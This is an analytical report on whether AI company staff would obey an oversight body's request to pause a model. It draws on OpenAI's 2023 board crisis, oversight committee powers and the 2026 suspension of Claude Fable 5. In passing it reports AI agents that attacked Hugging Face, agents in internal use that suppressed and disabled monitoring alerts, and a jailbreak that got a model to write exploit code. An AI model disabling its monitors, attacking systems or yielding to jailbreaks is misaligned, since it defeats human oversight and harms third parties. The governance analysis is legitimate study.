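# Whether AI company staff would comply with an oversight body's request to pause deployment

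## What an oversight body can ask for and what staff would have to do

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large models and then deploy them to customers (external deployment) or to their own staff and software agents (internal deployment). An oversight body checks those decisions, and may be a committee of the board, a trust that elects directors, a government regulator or an outside evaluator. It may ask for a pause, which is a temporary halt to a specified activity, with or without a set end date. Staff might be reluctant to comply with a request to stop deploying a model because they might have no way to confirm that the pause was real or that rival companies were pausing too. Some might also regard the request as a betrayal of the company, its mission or their colleagues.

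No study appears to have directly measured whether AI company staff would comply with an oversight body's request to pause deployment. The indirect evidence comes from disputes and pauses at AI companies since 2023, earlier bans in biology, and laboratory experiments on obedience and cooperation. How relevant this evidence is depends on who is entitled to ask for what, and on whose cooperation a pause would need.

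### Who can ask, and with what power

Unlike an order, a request carries no legal penalty for refusal. Most of what oversight bodies can do to an AI company is closer to a request, though the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fall somewhere between the two.

When OpenAI (2024) announced that committee in May of that year, its job was only to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Four months later the company turned it into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could now, along with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The following February, OpenAI (2025) described the same power and distinguished it from the role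 of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

The committee's present authority dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter) controlled by the original nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware's official news service published matching terms (Delaware News, 2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair has no seat on the corporation's board. A contract between the two is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

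The explicit power to halt covers releases. The approval right may also cover a training run, or the use of a model by OpenAI's engineers, depending on what "safety and security" means in that contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, has pointed out that OpenAI has not published a definition.

Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from Kolter, who chairs the committee, in the Musk v. Altman trial. He said that the committee "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions, that its questions held up other models as well, and that it met no pushback. This is about the closest the public record comes to a request to pause deployment, but the evidence is thin because it comes from the committee's own chair and the group gives no dates, models or reasons. Delaying a launch is also a milder request than withdrawing a model that customers already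 use.

Kolter used the word "requested", but the memorandum uses "require". The difference matters to the company because the memorandum is an agreement with the state, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes under it. An individual engineer does not answer to that court. She would receive the committee's halt as an instruction from her employer, which would decide whether and how to discipline her if she refused.

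Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence deployment only indirectly, through the company's board and leadership. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside counsel on the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this power would extend over time to a majority of the board. The trustees also advise the board and leadership, as Anthropic noted when it announced a new trustee. Trustees who wanted a model withdrawn would have to persuade the directors, who can instruct management, or elect different ones, which would probably take longer than a launch schedule allows. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the public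 documents, quotes the lawyers' statement that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the Trust and its powers.

Anthropic's staff also have a weaker written rule to appeal to than they once did. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

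A regulator may have to ask a court for an order. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks a state court for these remedies. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the order would also cover the testing and development of models. Until the court grants it, OpenAI's staff have no order to obey. Other branches of government can act faster, for example through the US export controls under which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026.

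Outside evaluators have access but no power to halt deployment. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024) announced agreements that gave US government evaluators access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, for joint research. The embedded evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) work much closer to the company's researchers. But at most laboratories, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

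That paper, published in October 2026, defines control in a way that helps in comparing these bodies. Control is an "effective capacity", held by identifiable people or institutions, to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, and block, halt or limit what follows while that can still make a difference. Those who hold it must also answer for failing to use it, and a right to warn or recommend does not count as control. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control, which is whether anyone can actually monitor and stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so.

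OpenAI's committee does well on authority over releases but less well on the rest. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff to support them. The nonprofit's board also overlaps heavily with the corporation's. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical campaign site, counts two of the nonprofit's eleven directors as sitting on its board alone after an appointment in September 2026. The definition also includes the word "effective", so a committee with every formal power would still lack control if engineers continued a deployment it had told them to pause.

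### Release, internal use and training

An oversight body that requests a pause has to specify which activity should stop, because a company can halt research, internal deployment or external deployment while the others continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats these as separate stages with separate safeguards.

A halt to public release is the easiest to check from outside the company. Customers, rivals and journalists can all send requests to the withdrawn model and see whether they fail. They would have more trouble noticing that a few partners had kept access.

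A company could withdraw a model from the public and still use it internally to write code for the next one, and an outsider without access to the company's systems would see only the withdrawal. The rules on internal use are also thinner. By Not For Private Gain's reading, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, applies to models in internal use, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 largely does not. The second framework is the one whose breach exposes the company to penalties under SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Staff may not be able to see all internal use either. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure, in October 2026, that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

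Almost no outsiders can observe training inside data centres. OpenAI's embedded evaluators are a partial exception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access may include model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation, and that one of them, METR, is to study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Legal powers of inquiry may produce less information than one would expect. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, though no court has tested the claim. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the allegation second-hand.

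Outsiders can see public releases most clearly, but these may matter least to a worried oversight body. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models during testing, and a pause limited to public release would not have stopped that testing.

### From the request to the stopped work

If OpenAI's committee required the company to withdraw a model, staff would first have to hear about it. Company leadership briefs the committee, and the committee would presumably give its decision to leadership, so most employees would learn of the halt from executives, in the executives' words. They might not learn that an oversight body was involved. An engineer on one of the two models that Kolter's committee delayed may have known only that the launch date had moved.

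Staff who do hear of the request then judge whether it is legitimate, which depends at least on whether the body has the right to make it and whether the body is right about the danger. A researcher who has spent a year on a model could easily accept a part-time committee's authority but think it badly mistaken about the facts. An outside evaluator cannot claim authority and has to rely on the evidence.

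Staff then have to stop the work, and the number of people needed depends on what is being paused. Withdrawing a public model takes only the few people who run the service. For research, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. With such a system, the consent of most researchers hardly matters on the first day, but it matters more in the third week, when somebody could restart the job or move the work elsewhere. A halt to internal use depends from the start on everyone who uses the model in their daily work, unless the company cuts off access centrally.

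Staff may also have to report colleagues who ignore a pause. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are parties to a dispute, and they were writing about raising safety concerns in general. Still, people who hesitate to criticise a policy will hardly find it easier to name a colleague. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished. A part-time committee would depend on that kind of protection for staff, because it has few other ways to learn that a pause has failed.

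Staff can refuse to comply in several ways, some easier for an observer to notice than others. Open refusal is visible to everyone and forces the leadership to take a side. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats that episode as a warning that actual power in an AI company may not match what is on paper. Staff can also resign, which leaves the pause in place, though a researcher who moves to a rival may do the same work there. Or they can quietly keep a job running, perhaps under another project's name, until someone checks.

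Compliance in form only is harder to identify. For example, a team might cancel a launch but give chosen customers a "preview", or officially end a training run but continue it as an "evaluation". Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on institutional theory to describe the organisational version, which sociologists call decoupling, where a company adopts a structure that earns it legitimacy without changing its daily practice. The people involved may not think they are disobeying, in which case they would sincerely answer yes if a survey asked whether they had complied.

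### What an employee has to believe about the others

Many people will keep to a pause only if they think enough others are doing so too, which is known as conditional compliance. Uncertainty about rivals therefore directly affects whether they comply. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its own pause in September hurt its competitive position. An ordinary employee usually knows less about rivals than the company does.

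A small calculation shows how belief enters. Say that a pause which others share is worth S to an employee, that pausing alone costs her L, and that carrying on is worth nothing either way. If b is the chance, as she sees it, that the others pause, then complying is worth bS − (1 − b)L to her on average. That is more than nothing when

b > L / (S + L).

With S = 3 and L = 2, the threshold is 0.4, so she complies if b, her estimate of the chance that the others are pausing, is above 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the formula distinguishes three influences on her decision that are easily confused. Verification, meaning evidence that does not require trust in the company concerned, can raise b if the others really are pausing. If she feels more strongly that pausing alone would betray the company, L rises, and doubling it to 4 raises the threshold to about 0.57. An order adds a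 penalty P for not pausing, which lowers the threshold to (L − P) / (S + L). With the original figures, the threshold falls to 0.2 if P is 1, and if P is above 2 she complies whatever she believes about the others.

The weak point is the assumption that a team gains nothing by carrying on when everyone else has stopped. It may gain a lead. If that lead is worth T, the threshold without a penalty becomes L / (S + L − T). For T = 1 it is 0.5. For T = 3 it reaches 1, and no belief about the others is enough. Game theorists would call the original case an assurance game, where people cooperate once they trust each other to, and the case of T = 3 or more a prisoner's dilemma, where even that trust is not enough. What verification can achieve depends heavily on which game AI staff think they are in. Proof that rivals have stopped gives them sufficient reason to pause in an assurance game, but in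 a prisoner's dilemma it shows them that they could gain a lead by continuing.

A pause is also less likely to hold when more teams can break it. Suppose ten teams could each break a pause on their own, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it. If they act independently, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For the whole pause to have a 95% chance of holding, each team would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping it.

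The teams are unlikely to act independently, however, because they answer to the same executives, hear the same rumours, and would all learn of a rival's launch within the hour. If each team still has a 0.95 chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two teams ever break the pause together, to 0.95, if they always do. Shared causes push the chance towards 0.95, so a pause fails less often than the simple calculation suggests, but more teams break it when it does fail. Breaches can also spread, because once one team has visibly broken the pause, b falls for the other nine and some of them may drop below their thresholds.

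### What staff may see as betrayed

Perceived betrayal is the belief that people who ask for a pause, or accept one, have been disloyal. Staff would differ on who or what had been betrayed. For some it would be the company, along with its revenue, its position against rivals and the value of their own shares. On safety and security questions, however, the directors of OpenAI's corporation may legally consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity. A director could therefore fulfill that duty by accepting a costly pause, and an employee whose savings are in the stock could still see the decision as a betrayal.

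Employees who believe in the company's mission may disagree about whether it requires a pause. One may think that pausing hands the future to less careful developers and so defeats the mission, while another thinks the mission demands a pause. OpenAI's Charter gives the second view some support, since it commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The November essay states both that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Korbak and colleagues insisted that they had acted in line with the mission of the company that had just dismissed them. Devotion to the mission is therefore a poor predictor of who would comply, unless one also knows what each person thinks it requires.

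Employees may also resent a pause out of loyalty to their own team. If it cancels a launch the team has worked on for a year, they may blame the committee that asked for it, the executives who agreed, or the co-workers who went along too readily. Verifying that rivals have also stopped helps least with this kind of resentment. It may reassure employees who fear for the company or fear that less careful rivals will win, but not those who feel their team has been let down. If verification depends on staff informing on one another, it may give them a further grievance.

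## OpenAI's board and its staff, November 2023

The dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is probably the clearest test so far of whether an AI company's board can use its formal authority to enforce a decision that employees oppose. It is a less direct test of whether staff would comply with a pause, because the board never asked for one.

### Five days

The board had the legal power to remove Altman. The bylaws of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting. Investors such as Microsoft had no vote. Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent, and with Sutskever they had a majority.

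Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

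On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day, a Friday. In the announcement, quoted in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. They also praised Murati, who already led the company's research, product and safety work. Microsoft's executives learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Brockman, who had lost his place as chair, resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

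Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. Altman campaigned from his house, which he called a "sort of government-in-exile," according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. The directors looked for alternatives to reinstating him. Sutskever recalled that they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy with the idea, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. On Sunday, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees announced their resignations. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group and offered jobs to the rest of the staff.

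The staff letter followed on Monday 20 November. Roughly 97% of employees signed it (745 of about 770), though Field puts the number at more than 750. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and wrote that its handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company". Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

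Sutskever's signature may have mattered more than the other 744. On Sunday night Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". By early Monday she was telling Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. When he asked if it was real this time, she pointed to Sutskever's signature. The other three directors were still a majority of the remaining four and could legally have carried on without him, but they chose to negotiate.

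The parties reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

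### What moved the staff

Because 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, it is hard to tell from the signatures alone why people signed. Only about 25 people did not sign, which is too few for much of a comparison. If half the staff had signed, one could check whether people with more stock or longer service under Altman were more likely to do so. Evidence of motive has to come instead from the order of events and from what signatories said later, in some cases under oath and with money or reputation at stake.

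The most obvious influence on staff was the lack of an explanation. They had one sentence about candour and had not seen the directors' memo. Murati could have told them more, but Toner testified in 2026 that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Most employees learned that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board only in March 2024, when Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, revealed it and she posted a note about it on the company's internal messaging system. The staff's letter had complained that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive. Its signatories did not know that Murati, the first to sign, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman or that, on Toner's account, she had been unwilling to serve unless the board could make its decision look legitimate.

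However, better reasons for firing Altman might not have won the staff over. Murati and Sutskever knew more of the case against him than anyone else on the staff, and both signed the letter calling for the board to resign.

The staff who signed the letter feared that the company would fall apart. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati said in her deposition that she signed because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care less about safety. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that staff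 backed Altman because they had heard only two possibilities, his return with a new board or the end of the company.

Toner had made the second possibility more believable. According to Sutskever, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She has said she was responding to a company lawyer who was trying to intimidate her, a complaint that *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) also reported. The nonprofit's duty was to its mission, so she had a point legally. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no. An employee who heard the remark second-hand, without knowing about the lawyer, would have had good reason to think that the board was willing to sacrifice everyone's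 work.

Personal loyalty to Altman was also real. The best evidence is that people resigned at some personal risk. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before anyone had offered them other work, and dozens more announced their resignations on Sunday, before Microsoft's hiring of Altman became public. The online displays are harder to interpret. Hundreds of employees posted hearts in support of Altman's return, but the slogan many of them used, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was as much about one another as about him.

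Staff also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. The evidence that staff acted on this motive is circumstantial, since few people would volunteer in court that they had signed the letter to protect their shares. When a lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend, he said he had not, and his own lawyer instructed him not to disclose what it was worth.

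Microsoft's offer cannot explain the first resignations, but it made the letter a serious threat. An engineer who leaves alone gives up colleagues, computing power and perhaps unsold stock. Microsoft offered to hire everyone under the same leaders, which removed much of the risk of going first. Some signatories did not want to move to Microsoft. Campbell signed partly to avoid working there, so her signature strengthened a threat that she hoped nobody would carry out. The directors could not tell how many other signatories felt the same way.

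How much pressure staff felt to sign is uncertain. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, and the staff had forced her off the board. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The heart emojis that staff posted publicly and the growing list of names would also have made anyone who stayed silent easier to notice, and threshold models of how people join a group predict that fewer people hold out as the list grows.

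According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*, Murati testified that staff, not Microsoft, organised the petition. Altman's text to her about sending the petition shows that he at least knew of it in advance. In April 2025, twelve former employees publicly opposed the company by asking to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). This is only weak evidence of hidden dissent in 2023, because they may have changed their minds in the meantime.

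Fear that OpenAI would collapse is the best supported of these explanations. Three signatories with little else in common gave it in sworn testimony: a director who had voted for the dismissal, an executive who had helped bring it about, and a safety researcher. But it was also the most respectable reason any of them could have given, and the director and the executive had to explain why they had changed sides.

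### Whether the board was right

Much of this testimony exists because Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI won because Musk sued after the statute of limitations had expired, according to an interview with its lawyers in The American Lawyer (2026), so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

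Toner defended the board in a 2024 podcast, which NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired* reports. She said the nonprofit board existed to put the public good ahead of profits and investors, and that Altman had made this impossible for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. According to Toner, the directors learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI startup fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. In October 2023, she said, two executives brought the board screenshots and described a toxic atmosphere. Toner said no one incident decided the matter, but by November all four directors had concluded that they could not believe Altman.

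McCauley made a related argument at the trial, saying that the nonprofit structure was meant to resist investor pressure but depended on the leadership to keep the directors informed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk at $1,500 an hour, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The directors also had a reason for secrecy. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, an open inquiry might never have started.

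The board's critics have mostly attacked how it acted. Sutskever, one of these critics, testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him. He had not asked other executives whether her accounts of their conversations were right, and when a lawyer asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but he did not say that the claims were false.

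*OpenAI*, an online commentary on Toner's podcast, is sympathetic to the board but finds its lack of preparation baffling. The directors had talked for weeks without a leak, so they had time to consult lawyers, draft clear statements and ask the complaining executives to go on the record. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the dismissal "amateur city" in his 2026 testimony and said he never got clarity about the lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

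Critics could also suspect that a personal quarrel led to Altman's dismissal. The month before, Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

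The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had neither explained how the firm reached that view nor shared its report, even inside the company. Under that wording, Altman's conduct may still have permitted the board to remove him, even if it did not require it to.

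The two sides are less opposed than they look, because the directors could have had good grounds for distrusting Altman and still have handled his dismissal badly. The handling probably matters more for the question of compliance, because staff could see little else. Research on fair procedure, discussed in a later section, also finds that people judge a decision partly by how it was made.

### The GPT-4 test in India

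An earlier episode is closer to a pause request, because it involved a deployment that should have waited for approval. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with OpenAI to review risky releases.

Some OpenAI employees knew about the breach before the nonprofit's directors did. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account of Altman's dismissal in The Wall Street Journal, an employee stopped one of the independent directors on the way out of a long board meeting and asked about it. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the breach during the meeting.

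When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in it. The company later acknowledged that some of the results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It is less clear how much the episode contributed to Altman's dismissal. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags, while Toner has always described a pattern with no single cause.

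A second dispute, over a model that The New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo, is easy to confuse with the first. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department did not think the model needed to go before the safety board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever put the story in his memo, but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, but he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events.

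The safety board was a modest obstacle. Toner said in her deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom.

These episodes show how a safety review can fail without staff openly refusing to comply. In India the deployment went ahead at a partner company, and the people who ran it may not have seen the missing approval as an instruction to stop. In Murati's testimony, by contrast, an executive told a colleague that the rule did not apply. An engineer who trusted that message could have released the model believing that she had complied.

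The nonprofit's directors learned of the test in India only by chance, when an employee mentioned it in a corridor after it had begun. Protected reporting is supposed to get such information to directors, but someone who reports a breach also needs the recipient to be able to act on it. The directors could question Altman, though they had come to doubt his answers, and they had no authority over Microsoft's engineers.

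### From a dismissal to a pause

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 took effect without the staff's help, so they had no instruction to disobey. They threatened to leave unless the board reversed it. The result is strong evidence of their bargaining power. If nearly all of a company's skilled staff can leave together, the threat alone may make a board give way within days, even when it has every legal right to act. Staff could make the same threat against a committee that demanded a pause, but the episode does not show whether they would want to defeat such a demand.

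The board also never gave staff a safety argument to accept or reject. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reported that Toner told The Wall Street Journal the decision came from a lack of trust and was not about AI safety. If a board asked staff to withdraw a model because it had helped testers attack a real network, engineers would have evidence in their own field that they could check, even if some disputed it. But the accusation that Altman had misled his directors concerned private conversations that most employees had not heard.

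A pause would also leave the chief executive in place, so the effect of staff loyalty would depend on his position. If Altman had endorsed a pause in 2023, the people who resigned for his sake would have had a reason to comply, but if he had opposed it, he might have mobilised them against it with much the same phone calls. Much would therefore depend on who delivered the request. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". A respected technical leader who explained a pause to her own team, and admitted that she had argued for it, would probably win more compliance than a statement from a board that most of them had never met.

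The outside option would differ too, depending on who else had paused. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff the same work under the same leaders. In the earlier calculation an employee had nothing to gain by refusing to pause. Suppose instead that a job elsewhere, doing the work that her own company has stopped, is worth V to her. She then keeps to the pause only if

b > (L + V) / (S + L),

where b is still her estimate of the chance that the others are pausing, S the value of a shared pause and L the loss from pausing alone. With S = 3 and L = 2, the threshold was 0.4. An offer worth 1 raises it to 0.6, and an offer worth 3 raises it to 1, at which point no belief about rivals is enough. A pause across the industry would reduce V as well as raise b, because a laboratory that has stopped has no such work to offer. If OpenAI paused alone, its rivals would have every reason to repeat Microsoft's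 offer.

Staff who can force a board to reinstate a chief executive could also press a reluctant chief executive to pause a deployment, if enough of them wanted one.

Campbell worked on the risks of advanced AI and would seem a likely supporter of a safety board, yet she signed a letter demanding that the directors resign, because she thought the collapse of OpenAI would be worse for safety. Her case suggests that a pause could lose the support of people like her if it appeared to threaten the company's survival. They would have much less to fear from a pause that covered a single model for a stated period, with a plan for what happened next.

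## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 under US export controls, June 2026

In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models three days after their launch, and they stayed off for 18 days. Anthropic's staff had to carry out this outside decision, whereas OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman in 2023 without the staff's help. Few cases come closer to an oversight body stopping a deployment, although the government's order was backed by criminal penalties, which most of the oversight bodies described earlier lack.

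### The order and Anthropic's response

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with tasks such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

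On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary to warn that users could jailbreak the models, or get round their safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

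Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting the models to any country or giving any "foreign person" access to them, wherever that person was. He did not tell it to take the models offline, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* also notes. The licence requirement applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export (a "deemed export").

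Anthropic itself decided to withdraw the models from everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time it had to comply at about 90 minutes. Limiting Mythos 5 to the American partners Anthropic had picked would not have avoided the problem, because they employ foreign nationals too. When the government later let some of them use the model again, it had to exempt those employees explicitly. Given the short deadline and the risk of prosecution for a mistake, a full shutdown was the cautious way to comply and perhaps the only practical one.

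Anthropic objected publicly the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that this should not be cause for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. These were the company's own tests, but Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway.

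Lutnick's legal basis was new. He used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three of the department's own advisory opinions had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would grant the power over remote access that Lutnick seemed to assume he already had. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed to.

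Anthropic therefore complied within hours with an order that it thought wrong on the facts and that outside lawyers thought legally doubtful.

### Whether the government asked first

It is unclear whether the government made a request before it sent the order. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded to the Amazon report by denying that there was a real issue and doing nothing. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the matter. The two sides also disagree about an earlier episode in which Anthropic withdrew a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. The White House says it had threatened export controls over that access, while the source close to Anthropic says the company acted without the threat.

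In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether his department had invited Anthropic to pause voluntarily before it issued the directive, and how long it had waited (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If Anthropic refused a voluntary pause and then obeyed an order within hours, the episode would allow a nearly direct comparison of how one company responded to a request and to an order in the same week. If nobody asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, the episode is evidence only about compliance with orders.

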